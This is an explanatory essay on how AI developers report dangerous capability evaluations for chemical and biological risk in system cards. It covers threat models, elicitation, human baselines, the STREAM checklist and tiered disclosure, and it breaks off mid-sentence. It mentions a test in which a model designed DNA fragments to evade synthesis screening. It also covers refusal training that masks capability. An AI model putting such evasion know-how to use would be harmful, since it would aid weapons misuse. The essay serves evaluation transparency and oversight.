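# Reporting standards for dangerous capability evaluation results in model reports

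## What a dangerous capability evaluation is and why its write-up matters

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. Developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these evaluations on new models. The tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The developer publishes the results in a model report (also called a system card or model card) and cites them to support its claims about the model's risks.

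Outsiders can seldom repeat the tests, because the questions are often private and the developer may have tested a version of the model that nobody else can use. A regulator or biosecurity researcher checking the developer's conclusion therefore has to rely mostly on the write-up. A low score may come from a weak model or a careless test, and a reader can't tell which without the details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, that governments need this evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little.

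### From threat model to safeguards

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and which AI capability would help them. The developer then picks tests relevant to that capability, runs them on the model, and compares the scores with a capability threshold. The threshold is a level of ability, named in the developer's safety framework (its published policy on severe risks), at which the model needs stronger safeguards.

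Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) contains a complete biological example. Its threat model, CB-1, concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known kind of biological or chemical weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help such people create or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

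Anthropic used three sets of automated tests here. The first was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, on which human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic treats any score at or above that average as notable, and Opus 5 scored 59%. On two longer tasks covering the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.802 and 0.872 against a threshold of 0.80. In the third set, the model had to design DNA fragments that would evade DNA-synthesis companies' screening. It succeeded for 7 of 10 target pathogens, short of the 10 that Anthropic had set as its lower level of concern.

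Those scores did not settle whether Opus 5 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and it treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly more capable than earlier ones that had been treated the same way. This is a precautionary classification, in which the developer treats a model as over the threshold because the tests could not show that it was under it. That decision led to safeguards that include classifiers that screen exchanges in real time, controls on who is exempted from them, a bug bounty, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model). Anthropic's marks for "notable" performance are thus separate from the capability threshold, and the company has to judge whether a model's scores against those marks mean it has crossed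 the threshold.

### Four kinds of test

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Question benchmarks are common in model reports, partly because a developer can easily rerun them on each new model. They can show whether a model knows a subject and gives sound written advice.

Agentic tasks give the model a goal, and usually some tools, and leave it to work through many steps. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a recent one in which the firm Sequitur Research asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A task like this can show whether a model can complete a job on its own, or at least the part that can be done on a computer.

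In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model at length for help with a dangerous project and judge the results. They can notice failings that an answer key would miss, such as the model's poor judgement about which plans are feasible. But the finding rests on a few people's opinions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of another Anthropic model, agrees with the company's verdict on novel weapons but notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

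An uplift trial compares people doing a task with and without AI help, usually with random assignment. It comes closest to the threat model, which concerns what a novice can do with the model's help. Luca Righetti, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, sketched an ideal version in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024). Non-experts would each get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and half would have only the internet. He expected this to cost far more and take far longer than anything companies had announced.

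Cost affects which tests a developer runs. An earlier Anthropic system card lists question benchmarks, agentic tasks, red-teaming and uplift trials, but for Opus 5 the company ran only automated tests, reasoning that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of its Mythos 5 model.

Righetti also noticed that most of these tests are informative in only one direction. A model that fails a fair test of protocol troubleshooting probably can't coach a novice through laboratory work, but a model that passes might still be useless to that novice. Evaluators therefore distinguish rule-out results, which are scores set as strong evidence that a capability is absent, from rule-in results, which are scores set as strong evidence that it is present. An easy question benchmark can at best rule out a capability. Once models score very high on it, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer do that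 either.

### What a bare score leaves out

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and concludes that the model would be of no real help to a novice. The score alone provides very little support for that conclusion.

Readers need to know which version of the model was tested, because developers train models to refuse dangerous questions and a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. To measure the underlying ability, testers use a safeguards-off model, a version with refusals or filters removed or reduced. The difference in scores can be large. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights as its flagship GPT-6 Astra but a looser policy on what to refuse. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra scored 63.3% on a test of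 biorisk knowledge and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate how much ability safety training might be hiding. This raised GPT-Rosalind-6 to 85.0%, above the company's indicative mark of 80% for "High" capability, which both earlier scores had fallen below.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI's 78.3% came from taking the model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts, and a single attempt might have given a different score. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI also corrected Astra's score on another biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra had taken the test with web search on and the models it was compared with had not. The form of the questions matters too. Reed, McCaslin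 and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 59% on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test when it had to pick one right answer, but 44% when SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed the test, made it identify all the right answers.

A human baseline, the score of people with stated qualifications on the same test, would let readers judge whether 60% is a high score. A model scoring 60% would be far ahead of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, where they average 22%, but well behind them on a test where they average 80%.

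The figure is also noisy. If the test has 50 questions, fairly sampled from those it could have included, the standard error of a 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, a range computed so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, runs from about 46% to 74%. With 500 questions, it narrows to roughly 56% to 64%. An expert average of 65% would fall inside the wider range but just outside the narrower one.

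Finally, the reader would want to know what score would have alarmed the developer, and whether the developer decided that before running the test. If it told an independent body in advance that any score under 65% would rule the capability out, the 60% is some evidence that the model lacks it. If it chose the threshold afterwards, it could have made almost any result look reassuring. Current reports still have gaps of this kind. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the company's biological verdict but complained that he could not tell what higher number would have changed it.

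### Where model reports come from

The name "model card" comes from a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a standard document giving a machine-learning model's basic details and performance results. The proposal was not specific to catastrophic risk. Model reports came to cover that risk as developers made commitments, including voluntary ones to the White House in 2023, and adopted safety frameworks that tied test results to safeguards. Companies then used the reports to show how they applied their frameworks. For example, the framework that OpenAI applied in 2024 rated models low, medium, high or critical. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company could deploy only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place, so test results could decide whether a model was released.

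Reporting was not yet adequate for that role, as Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) showed. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI had raised its CBRN rating from low to medium for o1-preview, released in September 2024, because the model helped trained experts plan an attack. The rating would have been high if the model gave meaningful help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. OpenAI concluded that it did not, because making a CBRN weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model can't replace. The company was still developing a laboratory study of that question and meanwhile relied on three multiple-choice tests.

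Righetti asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory and whether the model clearly failed it. A test supports OpenAI's conclusion only if the answer to both questions is yes.

| Test | What it asks for | Near-final o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Errors and gaps in molecular biology protocols | 74.5% (final model 81%) | About 79%, with internet access |
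| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Obscure practical details that published papers omit | 69.1% | No figure given |
| Cloning Scenarios | The outcome of multi-step DNA cloning work | 39.4% | 60%, with specialist software |

ProtocolQA was an easy enough test, but the model did not fail it. It did about as well as experts, though OpenAI had left out the expert score and Righetti had to get it from the benchmark's designers. For the Gryphon test there was no expert score and no sample question. Righetti added that hard multiple-choice tests often contain faulty questions, so 69% might already be as well as an expert could do. The model did clearly worse than experts only on Cloning Scenarios, where it had no access to the software that the experts used. Cloning Scenarios could also be the wrong test. The research organisation FutureHouse built it to see whether models can assist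 professional biologists, and a model that fails it might still be good at helping a beginner troubleshoot.

Some of this criticism is weaker than it looks. The US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview DNA software a month later and found no clear effect on the cloning test. Righetti replied that it can take months to learn how to get the best out of a model. He pointed to a Google security team that had connected GPT-4 Turbo to specialised debugging tools and raised its scores on a cyberattack benchmark from between 5% and 25% to between 75% and 100%. He concluded that he couldn't tell from the published evidence whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and that he didn't know whether OpenAI could either.

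He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough for him to make the argument, which other companies had not done. This gives developers an incentive to disclose less, since critics can most easily pick apart the tests of the developer that discloses most. OpenAI updated its system card in December 2024 for the fuller o1 model. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objected that the test data did not appear to come from the model the company had released.

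Model reports have grown since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts for tests relevant to its High threshold, tests relevant to its Critical threshold, threat modelling and safeguards. People still disagree about what a developer should report about each test, and there are broadly three views. Some want a full public checklist. The most developed example is STREAM, a 28-item standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025. Others want disclosure in tiers, with the sensitive details going only to trusted parties such as government institutes, because a complete account of a bioweapons test might help an attacker. Sceptics think tests can seldom show that a danger is absent, however fully the developer reports them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that arguments for a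 model's safety often assume that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably can't cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous capability arrives. The three groups disagree about how much a developer must disclose about elicitation, which people make a fair baseline, what an uplift trial can establish, how to express statistical uncertainty, how to judge from a score whether a model has reached a threshold, and what a developer may claim when its tests find nothing.

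## The case for a public checklist: the STREAM standard

Supporters of a full public checklist think a model report should contain what an outsider needs to judge each test. A reader should not have to ask the developer how many questions a test had, or look up a benchmark's academic paper to learn how experts scored on it. STREAM turns this view into a list of items to report, with exceptions for details that could help an attacker or expose a company's proprietary methods.

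### The argument for publishing

Some developers already share details of their tests with government institutes, but Reed and colleagues argue that they should publish them as well. The science is young and developers sometimes test under heavy time pressure before a release, so they are likely to make mistakes, and a wider pool of reviewers will catch more of them. Righetti's criticism of the o1-preview tests, for example, relied on scores that OpenAI had published.

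Rival developers benefit too, since they can copy each other's better methods. Reed and colleagues found that three model reports from spring 2025 each contained useful details that the others lacked. McCaslin and colleagues add that outsiders can use test results to prepare, for example by working on defences before a more capable model arrives. They think this matters most for models whose weights are released publicly, because the developer often cannot reverse the release.

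Replication is a weaker argument for the checklist. McCaslin and colleagues want reports detailed enough for others to repeat a test under similar conditions, but concede that even a very detailed report may not allow this when parts of the test are private.

STREAM compares AI companies with scientists. Several companies describe their safety work as a science and publish reports that look like scientific papers but often omit basic facts about method. Medicine had a similar problem with clinical trials and adopted the CONSORT reporting guidelines. Machine-learning conferences adopted reproducibility checklists, the best known of which dates from 2019.

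Other industries give reason to worry about self-reported evidence. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. Tobacco companies spent decades promoting smoking as safe, with the help of flawed research and selective funding. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it. Energy and asbestos companies called their products harmless while their own research contradicted them.

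These cases support openness in general better than they support a checklist. Volkswagen's data were false, and a company can complete a checklist with false data. Merck's conduct is a closer parallel, because outsiders lacked data that the company held. But raters using STREAM score only the tests that appear in a model report, so a developer that leaves out an alarming test loses no points for that test. STREAM reduces this problem a little by requiring developers, for full credit, to describe important evidence beyond the reported tests and confirm whether the score they give is the most concerning one they obtained. Readers would still have to trust those statements.

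### From Righetti's checklist to STREAM

McCaslin and colleagues say STREAM began as a checklist for analysing CBRN test reports in Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. Three lead authors each extended the list separately to cover gaps they had noticed in recent model reports, then merged their drafts. They sent the result to 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, each with experience in transparency standards for AI safety, the design of chemical and biological tests, or research on misuse. The team then devised a scoring system and tried it on several existing reports. Two of the eight authors work at SecureBio, which designed the Virology Capabilities Test, so they know the practical difficulties and have some stake in how developers report such tests.

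The team set four goals before drafting:

- **No superficial compliance.** They replaced vague questions, such as whether the report describes how the test was developed, with concrete ones, such as whether it describes the question-writers' experience in the field.
- **No unnecessary burden.** Reporting should not take a safety team much more effort than running a rigorous test already does.
- **No hazardous or proprietary disclosures.** A developer that withholds a sensitive detail keeps its marks if it shares the detail with an independent party and that party provides an attestation.
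- **Little subjective judgement.** Different people scoring the same report should usually reach similar results.

The evidence on the last goal is thin. Five people scored two model reports with a near-final version of STREAM, and the team clarified the wording afterwards. The paper gives no figure for how closely the five agreed, although a developer that uses human graders needs one for full credit under STREAM. When Reed and colleagues applied the finished version, two of them scored most tests independently, and then all three met to settle their differences, in a few cases by majority vote. They thought some subjective judgement was unavoidable and reasonable observers could disagree with some of their scores. All three had helped write STREAM, so their experience doesn't show how well newcomers would agree.

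### Twenty-eight criteria and how raters score them

| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would be strong evidence either way, a sample question |
| 2. Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and form of the questions, the answer key, who or what graded the answers |
| 3. Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, active safeguards, efforts to get the best performance |
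| 4. Model performance | 3 | Scores, statistical uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| 5. Baseline performance | 5 | A human baseline and how testers obtained it, or a reason for having none and another comparison |
| 6. Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected near-term gains, time for review, internal disagreement |

Each criterion has a "minimum" and a further set of details for "full credit". A rater awards 1 point when a report contains all of the minimum and all or most of the further details, and 0.5 when it meets only the minimum. If any part of the minimum is missing, the score is 0, even if the report contains some of the further details. Raters apply groups 1 to 5 to each test separately and group 6 once to the whole report.

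No test is subject to all 28 criteria. In group 2, three criteria apply only when people grade the answers, and three others only when a model does. In group 5, three apply to tests with a human baseline and two to tests without one. The maximum is therefore 28 − 3 − 2 = 23, for a test with a human baseline and one kind of grader. Without a human baseline, the total is 22. The six grading criteria don't apply to multiple-choice tests, which leaves 20 with a human baseline and 19 without.

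McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. They give half a point for honest but incomplete efforts. All criteria carry equal weight, so in a total, a missing question count would matter as much as a missing description of elicitation. The paper presents the results as a coloured grid, which is more useful than a total because a reader can see which details are missing.

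### The threat and a sample question

Criterion 1.i covers the link between a test and a danger. For half credit, the developer must describe the type of attacker, the type of weapon and the AI capability that would help the attacker, and readers must be able to infer which threat model the test belongs to. For full credit, the developer must state which threat model the test belongs to, briefly justify the test as a measure of the capability, and name any major difference between the test and real conditions.

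STREAM includes an invented example answer for each criterion. The one for 1.i describes attackers with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, who want to make a pathogen on the US government's list of the most dangerous agents. It assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major obstacle for them, and uses a troubleshooting test to measure whether an AI model could help them overcome it. It also acknowledges that the questions don't feature pathogens that anyone has used as weapons. A critic can dispute any of these steps. For instance, someone who thinks that buying materials is harder could argue that a troubleshooting test matters less.

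Criterion 1.iii requires one sample question with an answer, which matters most for private tests. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps in making them. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell whether those questions test recall or planning, or how detailed the answers must be. One sample question and answer would make both much clearer.

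STREAM lets developers black out dangerous information. Its own sample hides the pathogen and the protocol but notes how many steps and words the hidden passages contain. Published questions could also end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test, but Reed and colleagues reply that this risk is much lower for a single question than for a whole benchmark. Since the developer chooses the example, it could choose an unusually easy or harmless one, so full credit also depends on stating whether the question is representative of the test.

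### Building and grading the test

The first of the nine criteria in group 2 covers the number of questions. For full credit, a developer that used only part of a longer test must also explain how it chose the questions, because choosing unusually hard ones would lower the model's score.

The next items on the checklist are the answer format and any departure from the test designers' recommended method. These details can change the results. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 scored lower when it had to find all the right answers. It had seemed no better than the earlier model o1 on the easier version, where their scores matched, but it scored nine points higher than o1 on the harder one. The easier version may have been saturated, which would have hidden a real gain in capability. Multiple-choice tests can also contain accidental clues to the right answer. Yet some test designers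 have found that questions with several right answers are harder than open-ended ones, where a model can make up for limited knowledge by writing well.

The developer must then describe where the answer key came from and, for full credit, what quality checks it went through. Errors in the key can raise or lower a score. A key that rejects correct answers in unexpected units makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. Badly written wrong options raise the score by making the right answer easier to guess. Scores have levelled off well below 100% on several biology benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues cite research that takes this as a sign of errors in the tests.

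When people grade open-ended answers, the developer must give the graders' qualifications and affiliation, and state whether they were blinded, for example to whether a person or a model wrote each answer. For full credit, it must also report the number of graders, how it recruited them and how it settled disagreements. The method of settling disagreements matters because a majority vote can override a justified objection, and a single senior judge can have too much influence.

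The developer must also report how far the graders agreed, preferably with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each grader passed 80% of answers independently at random, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which is lower than the raw agreement because kappa corrects for chance.

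Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model as the grader. Under STREAM, they must then name that model, outline its instructions, and state whether they checked its grades against human graders or a different model. The choice of grader matters because models can recognise answers from their own model family and score them more favourably. A developer that did not check the grades can still get full credit by giving a brief explanation.

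### Forecasts, review time and dissent

Most of the criteria in group 6 concern the conclusion drawn from the tests, but three cover matters that seldom come up in discussions of test scores.

Under 6.iii, the developer predicts how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better prompts and tools, and how that would affect its risk level. If the weights are public, the developer must also look 12 to 24 months ahead, because outsiders will keep modifying the model. For full credit, the developer must explain the prediction and estimate when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold. Governments and suppliers could use this warning to prepare.

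STREAM's example forecast is less helpful than most of its other example answers. It predicts that users will get a boost of about 1.3 times on most chemical and biological tasks within three to four months, but it doesn't define that figure, and outsiders would struggle to check it. It would be easier to hold a developer to a forecast of the model's score on a named test.

Criterion 6.iv covers how long the safety team had to interpret the results before release. A report earns half a point for any statement about this and the full point for a rough number of days. McCaslin and colleagues note that some teams have had only days or even hours, which they see as a sign of hurried risk management. The number is easy to report, but it doesn't show whether the team could have delayed the release.

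Criterion 6.v requires the developer to state whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose. For full credit, the developer must also summarise them and explain how it dealt with them. In the model answer, three of eight team members dissent, one of whom found the observations from an uplift trial more worrying than its numerical result. An outside panel votes two to one for the original rating, and the company keeps the rating but tightens its monitoring. A real company has a reason to report that nobody disagreed, and outsiders can't easily check this.

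### The template filled in for an invented test

STREAM comes with a three-page template. One part covers facts that apply to all the tests in a report, and the other covers each test separately. The table shows a shortened version, filled in for an invented model, M, and an invented test on failed cell cultures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | One or two people with an undergraduate science degree and little money try to grow a known virus. Advice on laboratory problems would help them because beginners often fail at hands-on work. |
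| Version tested | A near-final version with refusal training removed, about as capable as the released one. |
| Relevance | The test measures whether M can explain why a culture failed and suggest a fix. It omits every other stage of making a weapon. |
| Strong evidence | A score below 35%, the average of 20 biology undergraduates, would rule the ability out. No score would rule it in. The developer gave these figures to a government institute before testing. |
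| Sample question | Insect cells stop dividing two days after transfer to a new flask. What is the likeliest cause, and what should the researcher do? Answer: too few cells went into the flask, so start again with more. The question is typical in difficulty and relevance. |
| Questions and scoring | 80 questions, drawn at random from 120, with short written answers. The right cause and a workable fix together earn one point. |
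| Answer key | Two virologists at an outside firm wrote it. Two others checked it and removed questions with disputed answers. |
| Grading | An older, unmodified model from the same developer graded each answer five times against the key, and the majority grade counted. Three microbiologists regraded all 80 answers (κ = 0.78 against the model's grades). |
| Elicitation | One answer per question, with web search and the report's standard prompt. |
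| Result | 52% in one run (95% confidence interval 41% to 63%). |
| Human baseline | 15 virologists from the firm's contacts averaged 61%, with four hours and internet access. |
| Conclusion | M may be near the capability threshold, and the developer adds stronger safeguards as a precaution. A score above 61% here, plus clear help to novices in an uplift trial, would have placed M over the threshold. |
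| Expected gains | Better tools could bring M up to the virologists' average within six months. The next model will probably cross the threshold. |
| Time for review | Nine working days between the last result and release. |
| Disagreement | Two of seven evaluators thought M had already crossed the threshold. The head of safety heard both sides before deciding. |

A full entry would also include details such as the grading instructions and the virologists' pay. This test uses a model as its grader and has a human baseline, so all 23 criteria apply. The sample question would earn the full point for criterion 1.iii. It would earn half a point without the remark that it is typical, and nothing without the answer.

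The entry lets a reader judge the evaluation and the claims it can support. The virologists' 61% lies inside M's confidence interval, so the developer could not safely claim that M is worse than experts. A reader might also object that one answer per question is a weak attempt to get M's best performance, and that a model from the same developer is a questionable grader, although the microbiologists' regrading helps with the second problem.

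### What STREAM leaves out

The developer could get full marks for that entry despite the weak elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues intend this, and they warn readers not to use a STREAM score directly to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a report can comply even if its tests or its risk judgement are badly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to see the flaws.

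Raters also look only at the model report, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear in a benchmark's paper but not in the report. Even though these papers are public, a reader comparing ten tests would have to look up ten of them, and the developer may have changed a test since its paper came out. Reed and colleagues note that developers could often fill a gap by copying a few facts from the original paper.

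STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues chose this area because governments have long studied chemical and biological weapons and because developers seem to agree more about capability thresholds there than in many other fields. Many of the criteria would also suit red-teaming and uplift trials, but they say that complying with STREAM is not enough for reporting on either.

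The STREAM paper summarises several overlapping proposals from 2024 and 2025. In 2024 Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues proposed Foundation Model Transparency Reports, in which developers would publish their test results with prompts, fine-tuning methods and code, and include findings from outside evaluators. Staufer and colleagues' Audit Cards (2025) concentrate on the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the evaluators' computing resources and access to data, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), covers tests in which a model carries out a task, and its reporting items include a benchmark's limitations and how to interpret its results. At the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Byun and colleagues (2025) suggested ways to run rigorous evaluations, including pre-registering the analysis and reporting prompting techniques,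 computing budgets and comparison scores.

Governments have given more general advice. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) tells evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, datasets and procedure. The EU AI Office and the French and Singaporean AI safety institutes contributed to the same series. McCaslin and colleagues argue that none of the earlier proposals covers the whole process in a form that a developer can easily use in a model report. STREAM is more specific, which also makes it narrower than the others.

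### Burden and box-ticking

The obvious practical objection is the amount of work. Of the 23 criteria, 18 apply to each test and 5 to the whole report, so a report with ten tests could need up to 185 answers, and companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules.

McCaslin and colleagues reply that they ask developers to describe their existing practices. Their own sample answers often needed only a few sentences. Threat models, model versions and standard elicitation methods need only one description per report, and outside firms can fill in the parts about tests they built. The researchers hope a clear template might save time. They consulted leading AI companies on this but report no trial of how long reporting takes a real team.

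The criteria mostly support the claim that STREAM requires developers to describe their evaluations, not to do extra research. A developer without a human baseline can get full credit by explaining why and offering another comparison, and one that never checked its automated grader can get full credit by explaining why. Criterion 6.iii is an exception, because developers that don't already make the forecasts it asks for would have to start.

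That leniency adds to the worry about box-ticking, because a developer could score well by admitting in detail that it did very little. Concrete questions do make empty answers harder to write, and a frank admission is at least useful to an expert. It is less useful to a journalist or legislator who sees only a grid of satisfied criteria. McCaslin and colleagues also concede that some requirements hold only "where applicable", and that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has ignored one.

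A checklist also depends on someone expecting authors to follow it. Machine-learning conferences require authors to describe their data, code and experiments. McCaslin and colleagues instead offer STREAM to companies as a resource and to outsiders as a way to assess those companies. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of methods in security research, argues more generally that a checklist an author may never have read can't replace a standard that reviewers expect.

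McCaslin and colleagues thought that versions of STREAM for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be relatively straightforward to write, and they expected to keep updating the standard. Version 1 was still the latest in October 2025, when Reed and colleagues used it. In August 2026 the security review found no reporting standard for language-model evaluation, though its search was not exhaustive. It evidently missed STREAM, which was by then a year old, so it is poor evidence that no cyber version exists. It suggests that STREAM was not yet well known among security researchers.

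## The case for giving some details only to trusted parties

Under STREAM, developers publish by default and need a reason to withhold an item. Some AI companies and biosecurity experts would instead tell the public what a test measured and roughly how the model did, and share the full methods and detailed analysis only with government agencies and other vetted readers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* applies this idea to biological tests, including benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials. The Forum based the tiers on discussions with experts and admits that some people would place individual items differently. It is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so companies that write model reports helped decide which parts they may withhold. Each item's placement therefore needs checking against the Forum's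 reason for it.

### The three tiers

The Forum would give information to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will do no harm.

| Tier | Who receives it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, outline of methods, full methods and results for public benchmarks, profile of participants, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations |
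| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models\*, in-depth methods, detailed analysis and interpretation\*, ways of enhancing the model's performance\* |
| Private | The developer and others who need the information for a decision, such as the evaluator or a security agency | Specific weaknesses of the model\*, training data, private datasets |

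\* The tier can change with the result.

For a benchmark, the Forum wants the public tier to include one sample question (with any hazardous detail blacked out), the model's accuracy, the human score, and the overall risk rating before and after safeguards. The limitations should cover any doubts about statistical power and how far the results generalise.

Even within a trusted network, the Forum would keep a full threat model mostly private when the possible harm is very large. But a developer could share a specific weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

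### When the result changes the tier

The Forum would normally name the model tested, but might withhold the name if the test exposed a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. Withholding the name has little use in a model report, which names the model being released, but the developer could still withhold the finding. The Forum advises against publishing an exploitable weakness before the developer has fixed it, and a finding that confirms a specific new biological threat might also stay private. Footnotes allow the same flexibility for some items without an asterisk, such as the exact subfield of biology.

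The Forum reports that some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a capability. Details of a test that found no dangerous ability give an attacker little to use, and outsiders need them to check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall risk level.

This suits readers who mainly want to catch false reassurance. It works less well for governments and researchers who want to prepare, because they would learn least about the most capable models. One report can also make both kinds of claim. A developer might accept that its model has reached OpenAI's High threshold but deny that it has reached Critical, and by this reasoning it would owe the public more detail about the denial.

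### The reasons for secrecy

The main reason to give some details only to trusted parties is that they would help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, and give as examples details about acquiring a weapon, completing critical steps of an attack, and little-known properties of specific pathogens. Working methods for getting past a model's safeguards raise the same concern. It doesn't apply to the number of questions in a test or the qualifications of the graders.

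The Forum also worries about "attention hazards", where a report contains no harmful instructions but alerts people to a route to misuse, or to a poorly protected model that is good at producing harmful information. It doesn't estimate how often this happens. Developers already announce when they treat a model as dangerous in biology, so a paragraph on grading would probably attract little extra attention. Describing which technique made the model much more useful for weapons work is a more plausible hazard.

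Developers may also withhold details for commercial rather than security reasons. The Forum mentions proprietary concerns about training data and custom benchmarks, and STREAM makes a similar allowance. These concerns can be legitimate, but they don't mean that publication would be dangerous. A report should give the reason for each redaction, because if it explains them all as security measures, readers can't tell whether the developer is protecting the public or its own business.

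The Forum's brief doesn't mention the risk that published questions will end up in later models' training data. That risk is a good reason to keep most of a question set private, but no reason to withhold the score, the human baseline or the grading method.

### Where the tiers and STREAM differ

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Research question | Public | Public, with the relevant threat model |
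| Headline findings | Public, unless they expose a serious weakness | Public, with the evidence that would have changed the conclusion |
| Limitations | Public | Public, under several criteria |
| Sample question | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions and a note on whether it is typical |
| Human participants | Public: expertise and experience | Public: also numbers, recruitment, time allowed and incentives |
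| In-depth methods | Trusted networks, unless the benchmark is public | Public: answer key, grading process, changes to the original test |
| Detailed analysis | Trusted networks | Public: scores that would rule a capability in or out, and how much each test counted |
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks | Public: type of attacker, type of weapon, relevant capability |
| Elicitation | Trusted networks, though some experts would publish it | Public in detail, except for sensitive parts |
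| Specific weaknesses | Private | Not required |

The dispute over threat models is smaller than the table suggests. STREAM's example describes the attackers' education, budget and main obstacle, but doesn't name a pathogen or give a sequence of steps, so the Forum might not count it as a fully specified threat model. Anthropic's public description of CB-1 is about as detailed as STREAM's example.

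The Forum would limit in-depth methods to trusted parties because datasets can be hazardous and benchmarks proprietary. Neither reason explains why the public shouldn't know how often two graders agreed. The Forum's public tier also requires enough about the analysis for readers to assess the results critically, so a developer could follow the Forum's advice and publish most of STREAM's grading details, though another could publish very few.

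The Forum and STREAM differ most importantly on how much of the interpretation of results to publish. The Forum would share a detailed account of what the tests imply about real harm only with trusted networks, and would publish only some of it in outline. STREAM gives a developer full credit only if it publishes the scores that would have counted as strong evidence and explains why it chose them. Without this reasoning, public readers can't check whether a score supports the risk rating. The Forum's case for restricting details is weakest here, because a scoring threshold seldom gives an attacker any practical help.

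### Redaction with an attestation

STREAM accepts an attestation in place of the details for any item if the developer reasonably believes that publishing them would be against the public interest. The model report must confirm that an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, received the details, and must include that party's statement. For example, a developer could use an attestation for elicitation when only sensitive details could show how thorough the testers were.

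The value of an independent party's attestation depends on what that party writes. One of STREAM's example passages, which illustrates a different criterion, mentions 12 threat scenarios that an invented company tested but could not describe publicly. The company adds that six US government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods and independently confirmed its risk category. This would be a poor attestation because the company describes the experts' view in its own words, without naming their agency or saying whether they had reservations.

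A useful attestation would need at least the following:

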